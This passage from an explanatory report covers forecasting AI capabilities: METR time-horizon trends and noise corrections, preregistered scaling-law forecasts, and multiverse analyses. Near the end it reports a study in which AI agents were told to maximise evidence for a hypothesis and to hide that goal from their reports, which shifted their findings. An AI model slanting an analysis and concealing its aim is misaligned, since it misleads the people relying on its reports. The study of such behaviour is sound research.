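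METR also used a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 56%, and that removing the noise would lower it by 36%. This correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. But it brought the methods closer together, with four of them giving 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that noisy task lengths caused much of the earlier disagreement.

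The table shows results for Opus 4.6. The values marked "about" follow from percentages that METR reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same β for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard method corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
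| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise, 99.5% maximum success rate | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min |

METR concludes that its results mostly stay within their confidence intervals under reasonable analysis choices, and that task selection matters more than the analysis. These intervals are wide, often extending a factor of 2 in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

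However, these intervals only measure the random variation from sampling tasks like METR's, not the effect of choosing a different kind of task. According to the author's notes, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That supports METR's view that task selection matters most, but it also means the intervals understate its effect. Most of the alternatives also lower recent 50% horizons. A consistent bias is a problem even when it is smaller than the random error, especially if it affects new models more than old ones.

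Choices that affect every model equally distort the trend less. For example, the METR author notes that averaging human times with the arithmetic mean would lengthen tasks by about 25%. If every task lengthened by that much, all horizons would rise by a quarter and the doubling time would stay the same.

### Where the trend starts

The doubling time is the number of days it takes the horizon to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, gave three estimates of it, each using a different release date for the earliest models included. The last column uses each estimate in a simple forecast of the horizon's growth from 12 hours to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work.

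| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 745 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 498 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 338 days |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast by more than 400 days, while using the lowest horizon in the previous table (5 hours 9 minutes) as the starting point would add about 109 days at the fastest rate. METR published these doubling times before it removed the penalty on β², so the correction probably lengthens the shortest doubling time slightly.

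Other people draw different trends from the same data. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending.

A trend fitted over a short window is more sensitive to errors in the newest models' horizons. If one model has a horizon of 1 hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 3.3 months. Lowering only the later horizon by 40% raises the doubling time to 4.2 months. Over the seven years from GPT-2, with a horizon of about 2 seconds, to a 12-hour model, the same revision raises it only from 5.8 months to 6.1. The METR author similarly says that it hardly matters to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon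 was half a second or 3 seconds. He considers the long-run slope the more important result, and the horizon of any one model much less certain.

If progress sped up in 2024, the average slope since 2019 will be too low to use for a forecast. Most of the longest tasks also lack a completed human attempt, so systematic errors in their estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

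### When progress sped up

An analyst can estimate from the data when a trend changes by fitting two straight lines and searching for the date at which they should meet. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, an amateur analysis, does this with METR's horizons and finds a break in March 2024 for 50% success and April 2024 for 80%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the break in February or March 2024. But *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024.

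The difference of about seven months affects which explanations for the acceleration are plausible. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. A break in October fits the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but a break in February or March requires another cause, at least at first. Several models without this training also lie on the faster trend. With so few frontier models around the break, its date is probably too uncertain to decide between these explanations.

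Epoch AI has also found a break in its index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% acceleration. The earlier rate is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* says that the data now go back to December 2021 but that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the earlier rate had been 10 points a year, the acceleration would have been 50%.

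The index also has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 need not equal a gain from 115 to 130. Stretching the top of such a scale would make recent progress look faster without changing the ranking of models. The post adds that a shared measurement problem could make both Epoch's index and METR's horizon show an acceleration, in which case they would not confirm each other. Time horizons do have a natural unit, but the analyst still chooses whether to plot hours, which turns steady doubling into a steepening curve, or their logarithm, which turns it into a straight line.

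Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the change in four measures and found it in three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. These results are reasonable evidence that something changed in 2024 on the kinds of task developers were training for, but weak evidence for a particular month or size of change.

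### Exponential or levelling off?

METR fits an exponential to its horizons, or equivalently a straight line to their logarithms. In its original data, up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line through the horizons themselves or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. METR rejects a sigmoid because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in early data can enormously change the curve's ceiling.

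Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 frontier models and concluded that growth had already passed its turning point, on 6 June 2025. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm. If a curve overestimates two models' horizons by 20%, the squared error is 0.64 for a model with a 4-minute horizon and 1,024 for a later one with a 160-minute horizon. The later model's error then counts 1,600 times as much in Ge and colleagues' fit, but the two errors count equally in METR's. A sigmoid fitted to the raw horizons therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

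The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error. They also fitted a model that multiplies the effect of better base models by the effect of reasoning, and tried exponential growth for both parts. METR's exponential is a limiting case of this model, with the reasoning part reduced to zero, so the larger model should fit at least as well. Its error was 2,875, because it was fitted to success on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. Since the fitting objective affects the errors this much, they can't show which shape of growth is right.

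Later models test the fitted curve more directly. A sigmoid that starts at zero reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted turning point and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's standard figure for Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, is almost 12 hours, and Globaia gives roughly 17 hours for the longest horizon METR had measured by April 2026. This particular sigmoid now looks wrong, even though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the lowest estimates for Opus 4.6 are much closer to the ceiling.

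Ge and colleagues' broader argument still holds. They presented the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and their model with separate parts for base models and reasoning predicts a later slowdown. With a sigmoid for each part, it puts the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecasts are similar to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps rising, while the two-part model levels off unless developers find another advance as important as reasoning.

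Growth could also speed up. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the next doubling takes 100 days and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of work. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon reaches the target in about 740 days. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about 540 days, and if each takes 10% more, about 1,020 days. These paths are almost impossible to tell apart at first, because a factor-of-2 error in one horizon is as large as a whole doubling. The METR author reports that a similar assumption in AI Futures' timelines model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

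METR's current tasks can't show which of the two forecasts is right, because the forecasts separate just as frontier models pass the point where METR can measure them well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already complete most of it. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A clear test needs longer tasks, with reliable measurements of how long they take humans.

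## What happens when the rule and the forecast are fixed in advance?

An analyst who already knows how the newest model scored can usually find a reasonable curve that passes through its score. She can't do this if she published her forecast before anyone tested the model. A published forecast can fail, so its success is better evidence than a close fit to old data.

### What a registration can and cannot fix

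A registration for a scaling study can cover which runs count, which curve to fit and how, what requirements the fit must meet before anyone uses it, what the fit predicts, and how to score the prediction. Feng and Frank's five criteria are an example of such requirements.

A forecaster also needs a scoring rule, because otherwise she can avoid ever being wrong by giving a very wide range. For a 90% interval from l to u, a standard choice is the interval score:

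score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The interval score for a 90% forecast interval is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance between the outcome and the interval, where 20 is 2/(1 − 0.9). The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts a benchmark score of 38–46% and another predicts 20–70%. If the model scores 44%, their interval scores are 8 and 50. If it scores 49%, the narrow forecast misses by 3 points and its interval score rises to 68, so the wide forecast has the better score.

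Registering a bad rule doesn't improve it. If Hoffmann's group had registered its fitting code, it would have registered the fault that stopped the search early too. Registration also can't undo choices made in earlier pilot work. A team might try ten recipes and register a forecast for the one whose losses lie closest to a smooth curve. The final run would still be a fair test of that recipe, but its success would be weak evidence of how well scaling laws predict ordinary recipes.

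Readers also need to know how many forecasts people registered. If each of five teams has a 30% chance of predicting a loss to within 0.2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If only the successful teams publicise their forecasts, the method will look much more accurate than it is.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes advance forecasts of GPT-4's loss and coding ability, based on models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. For the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor and made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the loss prediction was highly accurate but gave no figure for the error.

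The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that ask for short Python functions. The team set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. For each group, it fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are constants. OpenAI says it registered the predictions before training ended and used only information available before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

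This success was narrower than forecasting the whole benchmark. The forecasts were of the average logarithm of the pass rate, so they did not directly predict the 67% that GPT-4 scored on HumanEval. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. The team also could not measure very low pass rates, so it had to leave out problems that the small models almost never solved, which are where a new ability would show up first.

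Outsiders cannot check the forecasts. OpenAI did not say where it had registered them, and it withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) points out that OpenAI's report does not explain the forecasting method in detail. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so an analyst extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

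### Marin's forecasts

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since made a forecast for its Delphi suite (2026) that outsiders can examine more closely. Delphi is one of the training ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei analysed. According to *About Delphi*, Marin's description of the largest model, a preregistered forecast based on runs with 300 times less compute predicted that model's final loss to within 0.2%. Marin trained the 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP.

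An error of 0.2% is far below the 4% that Choshen and colleagues typically achieved with published models. A 0.2% error in a loss of 2.1 nats corresponds to an error of about 7% in compute under the illustrative law with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15. Marin has released the checkpoints and the data behind its plots. It also trained several seeds at the largest scales, so readers can compare the forecast error with the variation between seeds.

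Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but describes only the loss forecast as preregistered. The model description gives no results for the benchmark forecasts, so the 0.2% figure is not evidence that they were accurate.

The recipe had to set the learning rate for a run that nobody had tried. Part of the recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is about 0.19 for the largest run. Teams usually find such formulas by trial and error, and Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists many earlier trials with links to discussions and logs. In one of them, Marin rejected MuP, a method for choosing settings across model sizes, because Marin's own rule of thumb worked as well or better. Neither document gives the number of recipes that Marin tried before Delphi, so readers can't tell how much selection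 came before the forecast.

Marin's earlier models would have been much harder to forecast this way. Marin did not plan the training phases of its 8-billion-parameter model in advance, and says it reacted to changes in its schedule and in the available data. It also changed the recipe for its 32-billion-parameter model during training in response to evidence, including a period of unstable loss. Such changes may produce a better model, but no scaling law fitted beforehand describes the resulting recipe. A team that wants to test a forecast must either leave the recipe alone or register rules for when it will intervene.

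Marin later made a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (16 billion of 129 billion in this case). According to Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 when it launched the run, about a month before 24 May 2026. A summary published with the post says that the run beat this forecast but doesn't give the final loss.

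A loss below the forecast is still a forecasting error, even though it would beat a target. A final loss of 2.247 would be 0.2% below the registered value, and 2.20 would be 2.3% below it. The second result would mean a better model but a less accurate scaling law, so a registration should give a tolerance in both directions. It should also specify how to count compute, because the 6ND formula gives about 1 trillion training tokens for this run with active parameters but only 130 billion with all parameters.

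### Why one accurate forecast leaves other questions open

The Delphi forecast is evidence for the one fitted curve that Marin used. It is not evidence for every curve that fits the small runs equally well. Two curves for a ladder from 3.2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP illustrate this:

L = 1.7 + 0.600·(C/C₀)^(−0.150)

L = 1.6 + 0.7035·(C/C₀)^(−0.1283)

Here C₀ is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The curves differ by less than 0.2% over the whole ladder, a gap that noise in the training runs could easily hide. At 10²³ FLOP, the first predicts a loss of 1.88 nats and the second 1.85. If the final loss were 1.88, the first forecast would be correct and the second about 1.5% too low, even though both came from the same runs. The second curve reaches 1.88 with less than half the compute that the first requires.

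Mlodozeniec and Frei found cases of this problem among the near-optimal fits to the Delphi ladder. Analysts can use the largest run to rule out the fits that predicted its loss badly. The remaining fits agree at 10²³ FLOP but may diverge again at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Forecasts also depend on which small runs are included in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers a later phase of training on different mixtures of data and lets readers remove the largest small runs from the fit. Predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse when the cutoff is lowered to 2 × 10²⁰, and the fit collapses at lower cutoffs. An analyst who could choose the cutoff after seeing the large runs could considerably change how accurate the forecasts appear.

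Capabilities are harder to forecast than loss, partly because benchmarks are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points at a score of 50%. Loss is an average over a great many tokens, so it has much less sampling noise.

Small errors in loss can also become large errors in a score. In the earlier example with ten-token answers, if the forecast loss is too low by 0.02 nats per token, the forecast pass rate is too high by a factor of e^(0.2), or 1.22, so the analyst predicts 61% when the true rate is 50%. Multiple-choice scores present another difficulty because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed.

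Delphi's small models provide almost no direct evidence about benchmark accuracy. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of them, reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The runs behind the forecast were all below that level, so Marin used them to predict the probabilities, then converted those to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to other developers' models. An accurate loss forecast doesn't test this second step, which depends on which outside models the analyst includes. Those models may have been trained on different data or even on the test questions.

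### When a registered rule gives the wrong answer

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted curves to AI prices and capability scores, and its two versions show what a rule fixed in advance can miss. Developers often launch a better model at the price of an old one, so the study estimates how prices changed at constant capability. It measures price both per token, which is how sellers charge, and per completed task, which is closer to what buyers want.

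The method fits a regression to several months of data, records the latest monthly change, then moves forward a month and repeats. A registered rule set the window at seven months for comparing the price per token with the estimated price per task, because the rule required twelve monthly changes and a 13-month window left only five. In the first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, the price per token fell with the seven-month window while the estimated price per task rose. The two rates differed by 0.98 log units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.95. With the 13-month window, the sign of the difference reversed, and the price per task fell faster than the price per token.

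The rule prevented Zhu from choosing the window with the more interesting result, but the 17 months of data were still uninformative, and the revised paper withdraws the claim. Its estimate of the price per task now rises by about 120% a year with the seven-month window (0.79 in natural log units) and falls by about 38% a year with the 13-month window (0.48). These estimates start in different months, and both intervals include zero. A more basic problem was that the source had measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026. Two-thirds of the per-task prices were calculated by applying those measurements to earlier months.

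Zhu overrode another rule after seeing the data. The index fell sharply in August 2026, the only month for which prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. A check specified before the inspection required keeping August, but Zhu ended the series in July. Of July's 295 price listings, 286 had disappeared by August, and 233 of August's 242 were new, mostly because the source had changed. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. Dropping August lowered the yearly fall in the price per token from 52% to 40% (from 0.73 to 0.51 in natural log units).

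A registration is supposed to prevent this kind of late change, but here the change was justified, because following the original rule would have meant publishing a known error. The evidence for a fault in the data did not depend on which result Zhu wanted, the change made the headline finding smaller, and the revised paper reports both figures along with the outcome under the original rule.

The registration also included analyses that turned out to be impossible. One test for leaked benchmark questions was meant to compare models released before and after each benchmark. Seven of the ten main benchmarks were older than nearly every model in the data, so they had no comparison group. A trial run on simulated data with the real release dates would have exposed this problem before registration.

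The registration did make a wrong expectation visible. Zhu had expected capability estimates to be least precise for the strongest models, but they were most precise for those models because developers and leaderboard operators test them on more benchmarks. Without a dated record, an author could easily claim to have expected such a result.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers increasingly use AI models as participants in experiments, for example to study how the models negotiate or make decisions. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that these experiments need preregistration even more than studies of people do. A researcher can change the model, the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of retries or the treatment of refusals, and another trial takes seconds and costs pennies. The same choices affect capability tests, including those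 used to estimate time horizons.

She illustrated the problem with anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

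In the template she proposes, researchers specify the exact model versions, the full prompts, limits on tokens and retries, and rules for unusable answers. They must also report how many prompts and models they tried during pilot work. They can change the design in response to early results, but only by rules written in advance. For example, a team might commit to switching to a reserve set of harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

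Vaccaro argues that when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar, researchers can easily try many versions without reporting them. She is responding to some economists who see little value in registering such experiments. Her argument also applies to scaling laws because, although training the large model is expensive, refitting a curve takes very little compute. Sharing the final code would let others reproduce the published fit, but not see the fits that the team discarded.

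Registration takes time to plan, and a team may have to report an analysis that it has since found to be poor. Registering seems worthwhile for a forecast that will guide a large training run or a policy, but less so for a quick exploratory plot. Vaccaro doesn't ask exploratory researchers to register, but does ask them to label their findings as exploratory and to test the important ones in a new registered study.

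Before a study ends, a provider may also update a model without changing its name or withdraw it, so Vaccaro recommends recording the version and access date and keeping all inputs and outputs. Because new models keep appearing, forecasters who use released models can register a rule for including models, such as every model that METR measures before a stated date, instead of a list.

Researchers can also depart from a plan without saying so, or register it after they have seen the results. Vaccaro concedes that her template can't stop a dishonest researcher, but she argues that a dated record makes deception riskier. That is true only if somebody compares the paper with the record. Zhu made this comparison easier by publishing a log of every deviation.

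The evidence that registration improves research is encouraging but indirect. According to Vaccaro, registered studies in the social sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Registration may have caused this, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

### A worked plan

The plan below is for an imaginary team that wants to forecast a mathematics score. The team registers the plan in two parts because it must train the ladder before making the forecast. The second part uses invented ladder results to fill in the forecast.

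| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | OSF Registries, a public archive. Part 1: 2 November 2026, before the first ladder run. Part 2: 1 February 2027, after the ladder and before the test run |
| Question | What score will this recipe reach at 10²² FLOP, and how much compute would it need for 80%? |
| Capability | 2,000 word problems in a file with a recorded checksum; one prompt with four solved examples; one answer per problem, with no random sampling; exact match. Secondary measure: log-probability of the correct answer |
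| Pilot work | Three data mixtures and two prompts, on models of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team chose the mixture with the lowest loss and the prompt with the fewest unreadable answers. No pilot run enters the fit |
| Recipe and compute | Fixed code version and data mixture; 20 tokens per parameter; compute = 6ND, with embeddings and the last layer included in N |
| Ladder | Six budgets, each double the last, from 3.1 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP (510 million to 2.9 billion parameters); three seeds per budget |
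| Tuning | 32 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each of the two smallest budgets, judged by loss only. A straight line in log compute sets both for larger models |
| Exclusions | Crashed runs resume from the last checkpoint. No run leaves the fit because of its own score. A budget enters if its average score is at least 2%. The forecast needs five budgets |
| Curve | −ln S = A/C^α, where S is the score. Rivals: a logistic curve from 0 to 100% and a straight line in log compute |
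| Fitting | Least squares on the average score at each budget; 100 starting points; the ten best searches must agree on the forecast to within 0.1 points |
| Acceptance criterion | A fit without the 10²¹ FLOP runs must predict their average score to within 3 points |
| If a check fails | Publish the scores and the failure. Give no forecast or threshold, and try no other curve |
| Forecast (part 2) | Five budgets qualified, with scores of 3.3%, 6.0%, 9.6%, 14.4% and 20.0%. Forecast at 10²² FLOP: 42%, with a 90% interval of 38–46%. Rivals: 54% (logistic) and 33% (straight line) |
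| Test run | One model with 9.1 billion parameters and 183 billion tokens; final checkpoint only |
| Scoring | Interval score. Any result outside 38–46% is a miss, including a higher one |
| Threshold | After a hit, refit all three curves with the test run included and report the compute for 80% from each. After a miss, report none |
| Deviations | Dated public log, with the planned result beside any changed one |
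| Release | All scores, checkpoints and code by 1 June 2027, whatever the outcome |

The forecast interval assumes that scores differ between seeds by about 1 point on the ladder and 2 points at the test scale. The whole study would take about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than half of it for the test run.

The test run at 10²² FLOP is worth its cost because the acceptance criterion doesn't distinguish between the curves. If the team leaves out the 10²¹ FLOP runs, the logistic curve predicts a score of about 22% for them and the straight line about 18%. The actual average is 20%, so both alternatives would pass. At 10²² FLOP, the forecasts are far enough apart for a single model's score to distinguish them. Before that test, the logistic curve reaches the 80% threshold at 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, the chosen curve at 1.5 × 10²⁴ and the straight line at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Even if the model scores exactly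 42%, the chosen curve's threshold is still at 150 times the compute of the test run.

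## How can the disagreement that remains be measured and reported?

A team that registers its analysis commits to one set of choices, but readers still can't see what results other reasonable choices would have given. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results, so readers can see how much the results vary and which choices affect them most.

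### Running every combination

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They took a psychology paper that claimed fertility during the menstrual cycle shifts women's religious and political attitudes, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They listed five data-processing choices that the original researchers could have made differently, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile. Where possible, they took the alternatives from those researchers' earlier papers.

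After removing inconsistent combinations, they had 120 versions of the data for the paper's first study and 210 for its second, and they ran the original test on each. The paper had reported a statistically significant effect on religiosity in both studies, but the effect was significant in only 7 of the 120 versions for the first study and 88 of the 210 for the second.

A grid of the results showed which choices mattered most. In the second study, the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who said they were dating or involved with one partner. An analyst could count them as single, count them as committed or leave them out. Steegen et al. suggest rewording the relationship question in future studies, which would remove this choice and cut the number of combinations to a third.

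*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a closely related method. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, and a specification curve plots the estimates from all included specifications in order of size. Rows of dots under the plot mark the choices behind each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether the highest estimates all share one option. The analyst includes only specifications that suit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate others.

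"Specification Curve Analysis" applies this method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 estimated more deaths for feminine names, but only 37 were statistically significant. To test whether this could be chance, the names were shuffled among the hurricanes 500 times, and all 1,728 specifications were run on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the real data looked like data in which names have no effect.

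A capability threshold has no natural value of "no effect", so the shuffling test can't be applied directly. A version of it could test whether AI progress sped up in 2024. The analyst would simulate many datasets with a steady trend, run every specification on each, and count how often the estimated acceleration was at least as large as in the real data.

### Twelve estimates of one threshold

Suppose a team has trained six models with one recipe and wants to know how much compute the recipe needs to score 80% on a mathematics test. The table gives invented results. The team has counted compute both with and without the model's last layer, which accounts for a larger share of the total compute in small models.

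| Run | log₁₀ of compute, without last layer | log₁₀ of compute, with last layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 20.30 | 2% |
| 2 | 20.50 | 20.72 | 4% |
| 3 | 21.00 | 21.15 | 8% |
| 4 | 21.50 | 21.60 | 13% |
| 5 | 22.00 | 22.06 | 21% |
| 6 | 22.50 | 22.53 | 30% |

The analyst considers a logistic curve, a power law in log accuracy and a straight line in log compute. She can fit all six runs or drop the two smallest, whose scores of 2% and 4% depend on few correct answers. With two ways of counting compute, this makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

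Each curve becomes a straight line in log₁₀C after a transformation of the score S. The transformed score is ln(S/(1 − S)) for the logistic curve, ln(−ln S) for the power law and S itself for the straight line. The analyst fits this line by least squares and finds where it reaches the transformed value of 80%. For the power law with all six runs and the last layer included, the fit is

ln(−ln S) = 0.801 − 0.530 × (log₁₀C − 21.393)

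A score of 80% corresponds to −1.500 on the left, which gives log₁₀C = 25.73, or 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows all twelve thresholds. The two ways of counting differ by 7% at the largest run and by less beyond it, so the thresholds are comparable.

| Curve | Runs | Threshold without last layer (FLOP) | Threshold with last layer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | All six | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
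| Logistic | Four largest | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Power law in log accuracy | All six | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Power law in log accuracy | Four largest | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Straight line | All six | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Straight line | Four largest | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

The highest estimate is about 1,400 times the lowest. To find which choice causes this spread, the analyst calculates, for each option, the geometric mean of all the estimates that use it.

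| Choice | Geometric mean for each option (FLOP) | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Logistic 2.1 × 10²⁴; power law 7.1 × 10²⁵; straight line 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 116 |
| Runs | All six 4.8 × 10²⁵; four largest 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| Compute count | Without last layer 4.6 × 10²⁵; with last layer 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |

The choice of curve accounts for 84% of the variance in the logarithms of the thresholds, the choice of runs for 3% and the compute count for 2%. Nearly all of the remaining 11% comes from the interaction between curve and runs. Dropping the two smallest runs roughly doubles the logistic estimates but divides the straight-line estimates by 10 to 20. These effects partly cancel when averaged across curves, so the 3% understates how much the choice of runs matters.

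An analyst who changes one choice at a time can miss this. If she starts from the power law with all six runs and the last layer included, dropping the small runs moves the threshold only from 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so she would conclude that the choice of runs hardly matters. Li and colleagues mostly varied one choice at a time in their refits, as did METR in its checks on time horizons.

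Running every combination of seven decisions with four options each means fitting 16,384 specifications. Refitting a curve that many times takes little compute, but some choices, such as how thoroughly to tune the small models, require new training runs for every option. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend running only a smaller set of the most important combinations when each analysis takes a lot of compute.

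### When many analysts receive the same data

A multiverse contains only the options that its analysts thought of. Giving many analysts the same data and question is another way to find out how much they disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Such studies take a lot of work. A similar one in finance, with 164 teams, took about 27 person-years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026).

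Both of these 2026 papers used AI agents in place of the human teams. Bertran and colleagues used the football data, American election surveys and METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools. They gave four language models five prompts, which expressed attitudes ranging from scepticism about the hypothesis to determination to confirm it. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity but could choose its own methods. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor. In the election data, even the approved analyses differed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

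The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most determined prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the coding trial. The most determined prompt told the agent to maximise the evidence and not to mention this goal in its report, so these figures reflect what a motivated user could obtain. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the two most determined prompts and under a quarter of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor was one of the four models under test, so it may have missed some of the same errors as the analysts.

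Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same ten years of stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. One hypothesis was about whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%, and this choice explained 95% of the variance between agents. Written reviews by other agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports made many of their estimates converge, but mainly because the agents copied those reports' methods.

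Agreement between AI analysts is weak evidence that a result is robust. All 150 agents estimated growth by fitting a trend line, but 58% of the human teams in the original finance study used an approach that no agent tried. The spread of results also depends on which models do the analysis. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 agents from another developer, 34 measured volume in shares, and most of the disagreement about it disappeared.

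They then built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices in a published paper, another rejects invalid ones, and others run and check the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, with 1,755 specifications in total. The system reproduced every paper's original estimates, but the share of specifications that matched a published conclusion in sign and statistical significance ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, the share was 58% with the published definition of the outcome and 2% with an alternative. The median cost was $56 per paper.

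These experiments show that a single instruction can change which defensible analysis an agent reports. A developer who asks an agent to fit a scaling law should therefore publish the prompt along with the code, as Bertran and colleagues recommend for any analysis by AI. The experiments tested questions in social science, economics and software development, not scaling laws, so they don't show how much AI analysts would disagree about a capability threshold.

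### Objections to the method

Gelman helped introduce multiverse analysis as one of Steegen's co-authors, but he has since warned against taking it too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman consider it useful for criticising a study but less reliable for drawing conclusions from data.

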